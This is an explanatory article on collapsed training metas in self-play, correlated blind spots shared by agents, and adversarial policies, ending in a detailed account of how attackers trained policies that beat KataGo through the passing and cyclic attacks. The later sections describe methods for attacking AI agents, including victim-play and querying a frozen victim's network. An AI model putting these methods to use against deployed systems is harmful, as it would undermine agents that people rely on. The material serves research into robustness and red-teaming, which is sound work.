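# Collapsed Training Metas and Correlated Blind Spots in AI Agents

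## What is a training meta, and what does it mean for one to collapse?

AI agents often learn by practising against other agents. A program for Go or a video game usually trains against copies of itself. A language model may train in conversation with a second model that plays a customer, negotiating partner or attacker. This kind of practice has produced programs that play some games better than any human. But an agent learns to deal with the opponents it meets, and if they all play in much the same way, it gets no practice against anything else. Agents with the same gap in their practice may then lose to the same unfamiliar strategy. Superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents that amateur players can beat, though narrow practice may be only part of the explanation.

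### From the players' meta to the training meta

In competitive games, the "meta" (short for metagame) is the set of characters or strategies that currently dominate among players. Saravanan and Guzdial (2024), in *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes through Meta Discovery*, use the word this way and add that a meta is a measure of popularity. On Pokémon Showdown, an online battle simulator with millions of matches a month, a creature's tier, or league, depends on how often players use it. Metas usually change because players invent counters to whatever is popular, and those counters then become popular. A meta can also stagnate, and someone who practises only in a stagnant one gets very good at beating a few characters or strategies.

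An agent in training has a meta in the same sense, and depends on it more than a human does. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why with a solitary version of Go. A lone player who must surround territory on an empty board soon finds the best arrangement, stones all along the edge, and has nothing left to learn. An opponent who answers every stone makes the game difficult enough to have occupied people for millennia. As each side adapts to the other, they generate a sequence of challenges that Leibo and colleagues call an "autocurriculum". But the sequence can end. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) describes how an agent's experience stops being new once behaviour settles on a local optimum (a policy that no small change improves).

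*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganai and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the idea. Its framework has a pool of fixed opponents (the "menagerie"), a probability distribution for drawing from it, and a rule for what enters and leaves. The pool and the distribution together determine the training meta, which is the set of strategies an agent meets from its opponents during training and how often it meets each. The frequencies matter as much as which strategies are in the set. For instance, OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2 played 80% of their training games against their current selves and 20% against past versions, so a strategy that survived only in a rarely drawn past version would have been a very small part of the meta. A large pool can still produce a narrow meta if its agents all play alike.

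Game theorists use a related term, "meta game". In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018), it means a simplified model in which players choose among common styles of play, such as aggressive, tight or passive poker, instead of individual moves.

A training meta has collapsed when it has shrunk to a few strategies even though other effective ones exist. Convergence alone doesn't count as collapse, because some games have only one good strategy and agents lose nothing by converging on it.

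"Collapsed training meta" is not an established technical term. Researchers write of lost strategic diversity, overfitting, or various kinds of collapse, and they do not always mean the same thing. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) observed that agents trained together overfit to each other's policies. It proposed a measure of this, joint-policy correlation, which compares how well agents perform with their training partners and with partners from a separate training run.

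Other terms describe the narrowing of a single model's behaviour. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) defines "mode collapse" in language models trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) as convergence on a small region of possible outputs that score well. Each output looks good on its own, so only a measure of variety would reveal the problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) calls a similar process "strategy collapse". *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found "diversity collapse" in language models that had learned board games by imitating good moves, without playing an opponent.

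The two phenomena meet when a model with a narrowed range of behaviour is used to train another model. *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that learn to interact with users by training with a single other language model playing the user. The simulated user's behaviour was narrow, and the learner found tricks that exploited it but carried over poorly to other simulators and to real people. Yu and colleagues call this "simulator collapse", and it is a form of collapsed training meta. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports the same pattern. An agent whose simulated user gave highly predictable replies earned more reward in training than one with a more varied user, but its competence at the actual tasks declined.

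### The game theory, with rock-paper-scissors

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In *self-play*, an agent's opponents are its own current or past versions. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several forms of self-play by how they pick the opponent. The simplest always uses the latest version, while "fictitious" self-play picks from all earlier versions with equal probability. Most of the theory concerns two-player *zero-sum* games, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses.

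Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The *best response* to an opponent, or to a mixture of opponents, is the policy that scores highest against it. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third. In any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also earns, on average, at least the value of the game against any opponent (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, *Approximate Exploitability*, 2020). The value is the score under optimal play, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors.

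*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. In the form that *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) uses, it is what a best response earns beyond the value of the game:

exploitability(π) = u(b(π), π) − v

Here π is the policy, b(π) is the best response to it, u(b(π), π) is the average score of that response against π, and v is the opponent's average score if both sides played optimally. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, while choosing evenly among the three moves has an exploitability of 0. A player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20% loses most to paper, which wins 50% of the rounds and loses 20%, so the exploitability is 0.3.

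Results are *non-transitive* when A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is entirely non-transitive. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that most games people enjoy combine non-transitivity with ordinary skill. It pictures such a game as a spinning top, where height represents general strength and width represents the number of styles at that strength that counter one another. The spinning top narrows towards the best play. The paper also proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each beats the one before and the first beats the last. Most of these are poor strategies that no human would bother to play, but there are too many for any agent to practise against them all, so every training meta is a small sample of the possible strategies.

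As an example of collapse, suppose a pool of opponents has stopped playing scissors and plays rock and paper equally often. Against this mixture, paper earns 0.5 on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5. A learner that switches to paper therefore never loses a training game, but its exploitability is 1. If every agent in the pool also switches to paper, they all draw with each other and all lose to scissors. An agent that still tried scissors now and then would soon learn that it wins, so the collapse lasts only as long as something keeps the agents from trying scissors.

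Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, recorded something close to this in a small grid game where two agents compete to paint and lock tiles. One agent won 73.5% of its games against a randomly moving opponent after 8,000 training games, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Its win rate against its training partner, the usual measure of progress, stayed near 50% throughout and so did not reveal the decline. Singh calls this "competitive overfitting" and describes the end state as a Nash equilibrium between two narrowly specialised policies. That cannot be right if only wins and losses count, because an equilibrium policy would win at least about half its games against any opponent, including a random one. More probably, better policies existed and neither agent was learning them. The collapse was recorded in only one run. Since random play is not an effective strategy that training had left out,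 the result is better evidence of over-specialisation than of a lost good strategy.

*Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) describes something closer to a loss of strategies. Its chess agents lost their distinct styles within 7 to 13 generations when they evolved against opponents built on the same model. Lasting differences between the agents appeared only with a different kind of opponent.

### When a weakness is a blind spot, and when it is correlated

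An agent has a blind spot when it plays well in general but loses to a particular strategy, often one that does badly against everybody else. Exploitability alone doesn't identify blind spots because, as Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess agent with one line of play that defeats it is exactly as exploitable as an agent that always resigns. They therefore measure how hard the exploit is to find, by holding the agent fixed and seeing how much training an attacker needs to beat it. The attacker's score is only a lower bound on exploitability, because an exact best response is infeasible to compute in a game the size of Go. When the attacker fails, a better one may still succeed. If nearly everyone else beats the attacker, the agent's loss points to a blind spot rather than to a stronger opponent.

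A blind spot is *correlated* when several agents share it, so that an attack that defeats one tends to defeat the others more often than chance would predict. Suppose a tester tries a hundred attacks on two agents, and each agent loses to ten. If their weaknesses were unrelated, about one attack would beat both, so if eight do, the agents have something in common. But two weak agents that each lose to ninety attacks would both lose to about eighty-one of them by chance alone. An attack that beats every agent may also simply be good play. Clearer evidence of a correlated blind spot is an attack that works on a group of agents with something in common and fails on others of about the same strength.

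### Three ways to come by the same weakness

Agents can share a weakness because they trained against the same agents (*shared opponents*), trained by the same method (*shared recipe*), or descend from the same model or its outputs (*shared lineage*). A shared recipe or lineage can produce the same weakness in agents that never had an opponent in common.

Shared opponents may explain why independently built agents have the same blind spot. For example, two firms might independently build poker programs with different networks and learning methods, but train both on one server where nobody bluffs with a large bet on the last card. Both programs would learn to fold to such bets, and anyone who did bluff that way would take money from both. If this explanation is right, moving one program to a server where players do make that bluff should fix the weakness without any change to its learning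 method. A third program with a different design should develop the same weakness if it trains on the first server.

Agents trained with the same method can share a blind spot without any contact between them. For example, two laboratories might follow the same published method for a board game, each starting from its own random network, and the method might declare every game a draw after 200 moves. Neither program would encounter a long endgame in training, and an opponent who could prolong a real match past 200 moves would beat both. Retraining without the limit would show whether it caused the weakness.

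This case is harder to separate from the first in self-play, where the recipe also produces the opponents, so two isolated runs can end up with nearly the same training meta. To test whether the recipe caused the failure through the opponents, a researcher can add outside opponents that play the missing strategy and change nothing else. If the agent learns to handle the strategy, the narrow meta was at least part of the cause. If it still fails after ample practice, the network or the learning rule becomes a more likely cause.

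Separate training runs can also agree by chance. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained agents by self-play on cooperative games, where the danger is a shared habit that a new partner does not follow. In one game, two agents must meet at any of four equally good landmarks. The researchers trained five groups of four policies, each policy from its own random start. Each policy mostly kept to one landmark. A group covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, and in one group all four policies chose the same one. The researchers call this mode collapse, but four policies picking landmarks at random would cover 2.7 on average. The result shows that separate starts do not guarantee variety, but it is not evidence that the training recipe pulls agents towards a common choice.

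Their second game, a kitchen where two cooks make and deliver soup, does show a common pattern. In all twenty self-play policies, most actions involved onions, and the share that served soup rounds to zero. Chance does not explain this, but lack of skill might, since cooks who rarely or never serve soup have not learned the job.

Shared lineage matters most for language models, because developers so often build one from another. They may continue training an existing model or use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. For example, one firm might adapt a public model to negotiate insurance claims, while a second distils the same model into a smaller one that haggles over used cars. The two models have different practice partners and training methods, yet both might concede when the other side cites an invented regulation. To test whether they inherited this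 weakness, researchers could check whether the original model has it too, then repeat one firm's training from an unrelated model and see whether the weakness still appears. Lineage also matters in *red-teaming*, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures, because the attacker may be a model from the same family as its target.

The causes of a correlated blind spot are seldom as easy to separate in real agents as in invented ones. Two language models may share an ancestor, a training method and a simulated user. If one attack beats both, that can establish a correlated blind spot, but not what caused it. Finding the cause requires a comparison that changes one of the three and holds the others fixed, and for the largest systems each comparison can require an expensive training run.

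## Why does training against similar opponents leave weaknesses in place?

Most game-playing agents learn by reinforcement, which means they try actions, observe how the game turns out, and repeat what worked. They can learn this way only about situations that come up in their games, which depend largely on their opponents' choices. An agent may still cope well with a strategy that no opponent has played, because neural networks often generalise sensibly to unfamiliar positions. But if it responds badly, training won't correct the mistake.

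### How a pool of agents loses its answer to a strategy

Suppose a game has three strategies, A, B and C. B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each 90% of the time, and when both players use the same strategy, each wins half the time. Every agent in a training pool plays B in 95% of its games and A in the other 5%. The table shows the win rates of several policies against this pool.

| Policy | Calculation | Win rate against the pool |
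|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 | 12% |
| Same mixture as the pool | equal by symmetry | 50% |
| Always B | 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.9 | 52% |
| Always C | 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 | 86% |

An agent that gives up A and always plays B wins 52% of its games instead of 50%, so training drives A out. But A is the only strategy that beats C, and the agents can't learn this while nobody plays C. An outsider who plays C already wins 86% of games against every agent in the pool, and this rises to 90% once A is gone. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) makes the general point that an agent that seems inferior may be part of a cycle that is only partly visible in the pool.

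Training does not find C, even though C would do far better than anything the agents currently play, because the agents rarely or never try it. Many agents learn by a policy gradient method, which makes a choice more likely if it does better than the agent's average and less likely if it does worse. In a simple version, the average push on a strategy is its current probability times the difference between its win rate and the agent's average. B gets a push of 0.95 × (0.52 − 0.50) = 0.019, and A gets 0.05 × (0.12 − 0.50) = −0.019. If an agent tries C once in 10,000 games, C gets 0.0001 × (0.86 − 0.50) = 0.000036, about 1/500 of B's push. If the agent never tries C, the push is zero.

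With only three options, an agent that rarely experimented would still find C eventually. Finding a strategy is harder in longer games because it may need a series of unusual moves that work only when the series is complete. If C took ten such moves, and an agent tried each with a probability of 1%, it would complete C about once in 10^20 games. Most incomplete attempts would probably lose, so training would make the moves even rarer.

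Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that self-play tends to find the easy exploits by itself, and training then removes them. This suggests that the remaining weaknesses are mostly ones the agents are unlikely to find by chance.

The learning signal can also fade when one side becomes too strong. Researchers who evolve two competing populations have called this problem "disengagement" since the early 2000s, according to *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021). If one population wins nearly every game, the results no longer distinguish its better members from its worse ones, and both populations drift.

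### Why results inside the pool look healthy

When one player's win is the other's loss, the agents in a pool must average a 50% win rate against each other, whether they all play very well or all have the same serious flaw. In the example, the average is 50% both before and after A disappears.

This is why, in Singh's *Territory Paint Wars*, the agent's win rate against its partner did not reveal its collapse against a random player. Singh then replaced the partner with a random player in 20% of training games. Across ten runs with this change, the agent's final win rate against the random player averaged 77.1% and ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%.

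It's unclear how much of this improvement came from more varied opponents. Singh compared ten runs with the change to only one without it, and tested the agents against the same random player that the change had added to their training. Other runs suggest that the learning method mattered at least as much. In one, Singh kept the random opponents but removed a technique that helps an agent credit its early moves for the final result. That agent won only 9.6% of its games against the random player. Another, whose inputs Singh left unscaled, won 12.6%. Both agents had played about a fifth of their training games against the random player. So when an agent's results collapse against an outsider, narrow training opponents aren't necessarily the cause.

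Choosing agents by their results within a pool can also discard the ones that play best against outside opponents. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares several ways of training agents for a card game that involves luck and hidden cards. One method, A-plus, did best against all four outside opponents: a random player, a hand-written program and two language models. But in a playoff among the 20 trained agents, the A-plus agents finished near the bottom. Late in training, they had faced fixed opponents instead of earlier versions of themselves in 58–60% of their games, about twice the share under a rival method.

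However, fixed opponents do not always help. *MARSHAL* (2025) reports that language models trained against fixed expert opponents did markedly worse on games outside their training than models trained by self-play. A single fixed opponent may be a narrower training meta than a copy of the model that keeps changing. The fixed opponents in *Alpha-Kitten* probably helped because they played very differently from one another.

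### Measuring dependence on training partners

To measure joint-policy correlation, Lanctot and colleagues repeat the same two-player experiment several times and change only the random seed, which sets the starting point and the chance events of each run. They then pair every first player with every second player and record the average total score of each pair in a matrix. The diagonal holds the pairs that trained together, and the other entries hold pairs of strangers. If D is the average on the diagonal and O the average elsewhere, then:

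proportional loss = (D − O) / D

Lanctot and colleagues applied this to simple grid games where each agent sees only the area around it. In Laser Tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. In Gathering, agents collect apples, and in Pathfind, both agents score when both reach their destinations.

| Game | Trained together (D) | Strangers (O) | Proportional loss |
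|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser Tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser Tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The published averages for the middle map actually give a loss of 60.7%, so one of those three numbers is slightly off.)

In Laser Tag experiments by Lanctot and colleagues, agents on the largest map lost nearly three quarters of their score when they played with an agent they hadn't trained with, even though it had been trained in exactly the same way. The loss was greater on larger maps, where agents could see less of the map. When the team trained agents against mixtures of earlier policies, using a version of their method "policy-space response oracles", the loss on the smallest map fell to 5.5%.

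The matrix shows that agents adapted to their partner's particular habits, and that those habits differed between runs even though the training method was the same. It cannot show that one agent exploited the other, because it uses the two players' combined score. The differences between runs are evidence that a shared training method doesn't always lead to the same training meta. In Laser Tag, agents from different runs may well have had different blind spots.

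Practising against a narrow range of opponents is mainly a problem where success depends on what the other player does. Gathering and Pathfind show hardly any loss, presumably because an agent can do well in them without responding much to the other player. *PillagerBench* (2025) found a similar contrast in the video game Minecraft, where an agent built on a language model played 20 consecutive rounds against a copy of itself. In a scenario where the opponent's strategy mattered, the agent became too specialised and did worse against a different opponent. In another, where opponents had little effect on each other's work, practice with the copy could improve its results against other opponents too.

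### How an adapting opponent exposes a weakness

A weakness doesn't hurt an agent's results until an opponent exploits it. In *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Kujur (2026) measured how much the harm depends on the opponent. The main experiment used Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which each player puts in one chip and can then only bet or pass. With optimal play, the first player loses about 0.06 chips per hand.

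Kujur trained agents by self-play for 20,000 hands and, halfway through, removed the first player's option to bet. Since calling counts as betting, that player could only check, then fold to any bet. Within about four hands, its average result fell from −0.04 to −0.93 chips.

The opponent's best response is to bet every time, which wins the first player's chip on every hand. The agents still chose at random in 15% of their decisions, and half of those choices were bets, so the opponent bet 92.5% of the time. The remaining hands averaged zero. This predicts a result of −0.925, close to the new figure of −0.926 that Kujur measured.

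The same helpless player lost much less to other opponents:

| Opponent after the change | First player's average result per hand |
|---|---|
| Frozen: all learning stops at the change | −0.14 |
| Fixed equilibrium policy | −0.23 |
| Population of five policies | −0.42 |
| Continued self-play | −0.93 |

Kujur concludes that the collapse happens because the players keep adapting to each other. This explains the size of the loss, since a frozen opponent never learns to bet every time, but it doesn't show that narrow practice creates weaknesses. The first player had no decisions left to make, so it couldn't learn or forget a defence, and its policy was equally exploitable in all four cases. When Kujur left it one real decision, whether to call or fold after a bet, its result stayed close to normal at −0.065.

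The experiment shows that a pool of opponents can make a severe weakness look mild. A developer who saw a loss of 0.14 chips per hand might not worry, although a better opponent would take almost a whole chip.

The population result is also less encouraging than Kujur suggests. It comes from three runs, compared with five for the frozen result. The loss grew with population size, with reported averages of −0.28 for three policies, −0.42 for five and −0.60 for fifteen, although Kujur writes that larger populations reduced it. Perhaps each additional policy gave the opponent another chance to discover constant betting.

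### What fictitious play guarantees

Game theorists can reply to the A, B, C example that a good enough form of self-play would find C and eventually reach equilibrium. The standard version is fictitious play, in which each player chooses a best response to the other's full record of play. George Brown introduced it in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved that year that it converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, as Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) recount in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*.

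Suppose the pool's record consists of 100 games, 95 with B and 5 with A, and both players now switch to fictitious play. The best response is C, which wins 86% of games against the record. Both players choose C for about 185 games, until C makes up so much of the record that A becomes the best response. They then play A for about 270 games, B for about as long, and then C again. At the first three changes of strategy, the best response wins about 63%, 57% and 54% of games against the record. The advantage keeps shrinking as the record approaches an equal mixture of A, B and C, which no strategy beats.

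However, only the average of past play converges. At any moment, both players are using a single strategy, and an outsider with the right counter would beat it 90% of the time. To benefit from the theorem, a developer would have to deploy the average of all past policies, for instance by drawing one at random before each game, but developers often deploy the latest agent instead.

The theorem also assumes that each player knows how every strategy would have done against the record, including strategies nobody has tried, which is how the players find C immediately. An agent that learns from its own games gets no signal about untried strategies. Adding old versions of the agents to the pool may not help either. If the pool has only ever played A and B, no old version plays C, so the agents still can't practise against it.

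Reinforcement learning can search for an approximate best response, but this takes a lot of computation because each step of fictitious play then requires solving an entire learning problem, as Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. Fictitious self-play takes less computation, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that drawing opponents evenly from all past versions means playing many games against much weaker ones, from which the agent learns little.

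Even with perfect best responses, convergence may take too long to be useful. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the distance from equilibrium, measured by what the players could still gain from best responses, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t steps. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) refuted this with a ten-strategy game in which convergence is slower however players choose between equally good responses. Abernethy and colleagues then proved that there is no general limit to how slow convergence can be. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies in which the distance shrinks like t^(−1/k). For k = 2, a tenfold improvement takes 100 times as many steps. For k = 8, where the game has 76 strategies, it takes 100 million times as many. These games were built to be difficult, and convergence may be much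 faster in typical ones.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, fictitious play may never converge. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a variation on rock-paper-scissors, found by Lloyd Shapley in 1964, in which the players' gains and losses don't cancel out and fictitious play never reaches equilibrium. A negotiation in which both sides can gain also falls outside Robinson's theorem.

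### Cycling in self-play

Balduzzi and colleagues explain that training only against the latest version relies on the assumption that if each new agent beats the one before, it also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails when results are non-transitive, and self-play can then go in circles.

They illustrate this with the "disc game", in which each agent is a point v = (v₁, v₂) in a disc and its score against another agent w is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. The score depends on each point's distance from the centre and the angle between them. For points at the edge of the disc, the best response to any agent is the point a quarter turn clockwise from it. If an agent repeatedly switches to the best response, each new version therefore beats the previous one by the largest possible margin. But after two switches the agent only draws with its original version, after three it loses to that version by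 the largest possible margin, and after four it is back where it began.

Balduzzi and colleagues also tested self-play in two games about dividing limited resources. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player spreads ten coins over three areas, and whoever has more coins in an area wins it. The final self-play agent did worse than populations that had trained against mixtures of earlier agents. The comparison is a little unfair, because a population can combine several strategies while a single agent cannot. When the researchers kept all the agents from self-play, the group still came last in the other game but slightly outperformed two of the three population methods in Colonel Blotto. This suggests that self-play in Colonel Blotto had produced useful strategies and later lost them.

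In the A, B, C example, a pool that sometimes tries C will cycle, and its weakness will change as it moves from one strategy to the next. In a collapsed training meta, the pool never tries C, so it stays on B and the same attack keeps working. In both cases, agents that train together are likely to have the same weakness at the same time.

### Whether stronger agents have fewer weaknesses

Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top hypothesis gives a reason to expect the problem to shrink. If styles that counter one another become rarer as skill rises, a very strong agent should rarely lose to an unusual strategy.

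Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a pool of opponents contains every style that matters at some skill level, any agent that beats every member of the pool has reached a higher level. Beating a pool that lacks some of those styles doesn't guarantee this. In the A, B, C example, an agent that always plays B beats the pool but is no better in general.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also reports a simple simulation of training in a range of games. Each pool started with the weakest strategies available, and at every step a new strategy that beat the pool on average replaced the oldest member. Small pools cycled through strategies in every real game tested. Above a certain size, which varied by game, almost all pools reached the best strategy. So the spinning-top structure helps most when the training meta is already broad, and its guarantee fails when the meta has collapsed.

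The evidence for the shape is also limited. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 agents per game, but even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 strategies. Nearly all the agents, except in StarCraft II, were search programs that differed in how far they looked ahead and in their random choices. Nobody had trained these programs to beat a particular opponent, so the sample could easily have missed a weak strategy that beats a strong agent. Such strategies exist in Go, where Wang and colleagues trained attackers that beat a superhuman program but lose to most amateurs.

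The best evidence for self-play comes from Rudolph and colleagues, who compared seven learning algorithms in more than 7,000 training runs on five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The games were Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Fairly simple policy gradient methods, trained by self-play, matched or outperformed methods based on fictitious play and other game-theoretic algorithms. These policy gradient methods limited how much a policy could change at each step and rewarded randomness more than is usual when a single agent learns alone. In the A, B, C example, an agent trained this way would keep trying C.

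Four of the five games Rudolph and colleagues used are similar, they tested only one version of most rival methods, and they stopped each run after 10 million steps. They do not claim to have settled the matter, but their results suggest that the main danger is that agents stop trying alternatives, and that self-play can avoid this in games of this size. Added randomness is less likely to be enough in Go or StarCraft II, where an unfamiliar strategy may need dozens of coordinated moves to produce an advantage.

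## How were superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents?

An agent trained only to beat one opponent can find weaknesses that self-play misses. Researchers call such an agent an *adversarial policy* and its opponent the *victim*. The adversary wins by legal play but is often weak against other opponents. The method began with simulated robots, and in 2022 researchers used it to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

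### Robots that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) attacked agents that other researchers had trained and published. The agents, which control simulated humanoid robots in two-player contests, had learned by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each agent and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million time steps.

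In one of the games, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker wins 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker wins 86% without ever standing up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. MIT Technology Review describes victims that collapse in a heap or wriggle around in circles.

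The runner's network takes the positions of the blocker's joints as inputs, so an adversarial blocker can affect the runner through its posture alone. To test this explanation, Gleave and colleagues replaced those inputs with fixed values from a typical starting position, so the runner could not see its opponent.

| Blocker | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a runner that cannot |
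|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Losing sight of a normal blocker hurts the runner, as one would expect. Losing sight of the adversary makes the runner almost unbeatable.

Not just any unfamiliar behaviour would have confused the runner in You Shall Not Pass. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues' *Adversarial Policies* (2019), an earlier version of the work, reports that a blocker that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1% of the time. The runner coped with most strange opponents, and finding one it couldn't handle took training.

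The attack's success varied by victim and by type of robot. In a sumo contest, where a robot loses if it falls, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, which had trained in the same way from different random starts, adversaries won only 62% and 45% of bouts, and ordinary opponents did better. Training these agents in the same way therefore did not make them equally vulnerable. With four-legged robots, the adversaries won at most 12% of bouts. Gleave and colleagues suspect this is because the adversary controls fewer of the victim's inputs (15 numbers instead of 24), although a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple.

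The victims beat a range of normal opponents, so they had not simply adapted to one partner as the Laser Tag agents had. But when Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against a random mix of the adversary and a normal blocker, the adversary's win rate fell from nearly 90% to about 10%. This suggests that the runner had been losing at least partly because its original training did not include the adversary's strategy. However, a new adversary learned to lie on the ground and trip the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first adversary had against the original runner.

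### KataGo and the rules of Go

These robots were not especially good at their games, and a much stronger agent might not share their weakness. Wang and colleagues, including four of the robot researchers, chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a grid. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the computer rules that Wang and colleagues used, each player scores a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point that only their stones surround.

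David Wu released KataGo in 2019. Its neural network takes in the board and outputs probabilities for the next move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses the network to look ahead, and the number of positions it examines before each move is its number of visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional with no search and becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. The version they attacked had learned from about 57 million games of self-play. Its training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, each equal to one day of computing on a V100, a common data-centre chip.

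### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues call their method "victim-play". The adversary plays all its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own turns, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

The adversary's network is much smaller than KataGo's and starts with random weights. A random start encourages exploration of unusual play, whereas a copy of KataGo might only have become a slightly stronger version of the same program. But a random player loses nearly every game against a strong one, so wins and losses give it little guidance. The adversary therefore also learns to predict other things, such as which player will own each point at the end, which lets it learn about Go even from games it loses.

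Like KataGo, the adversary searches before it moves. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's own network would predict KataGo's replies poorly, so its search uses KataGo's network instead. This lets the adversary plan for mistakes that KataGo will make. The attackers needed to run KataGo's network on positions of their choice, but they did not need to see its weights.

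The main version of this search assumes KataGo plays without any search of its own, which takes little compute but underestimates KataGo. An exact version reruns KataGo's whole search for every reply it considers. When KataGo uses 1,000 visits, the adversary's search then takes about 1,000 times as much compute.

Finally, the adversary trains against progressively stronger opponents. It starts with an early version of KataGo without search and moves on to a later one when it wins more than half its games. Once the adversary can beat the latest version, KataGo gets 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. At this stage the adversary has to win 75% of its games before moving on.

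Searching for weaknesses this way is easier than in self-play for several reasons. The victim never adapts, so a trick that works keeps working while the adversary improves it. Early in training, the adversary can win against versions of KataGo that make simpler mistakes. And because it never has to play other opponents, it can enter positions that would be hopeless against a player without the weakness.

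### The passing attack

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary takes a small territory in one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, and places weak stones there. KataGo's network treats the game as won and passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. A player only scores territory that it alone surrounds, so KataGo gets no points for the area where the adversary's weak stones remain, and the adversary wins with the points from its corner.

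Wang and colleagues report that this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the three in which it didn't. After its final move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, but it lost by about 86.

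KataGo made a real mistake, though a Go player might call its loss a technicality. Two humans would agree that the weak stones were dead and remove them before counting, and KataGo would win easily. But Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo had trained under variants of the computer rules, received the rules in force as an input, and had its options for human-style play switched off. The mistake was shallow, since the adversary could not exploit KataGo once KataGo searched with 32 visits per move.

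To block the trick, Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo's code. KataGo may not pass until its only remaining moves are inside territory that the opponent could not take even if KataGo never answered. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games of a new test. The rule barely affected KataGo's strength, but it made KataGo vulnerable in standoffs called *seki*, in which whoever plays first loses stones and the right choice is to pass. Another adversary learned to set these up, and it beat the version of KataGo with the rule but lost to the version without it.

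### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure against KataGo with the passing rule in place. The new adversary needed far more training, about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% as much as KataGo.

At first, the adversary beat early versions of KataGo with no pattern a human expert could make out. After about 220 million training steps, it was getting the latest version to build large groups with few liberties. From about 270 million steps, it relied mostly on one strategy, now known as the cyclic attack, but it struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps.

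The adversary starts with a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group, joining its own stones into a ring. The adversary then gradually builds a second ring around the first while KataGo collects points elsewhere. When the outer ring is tight enough, the adversary fills the last liberties of KataGo's ring and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

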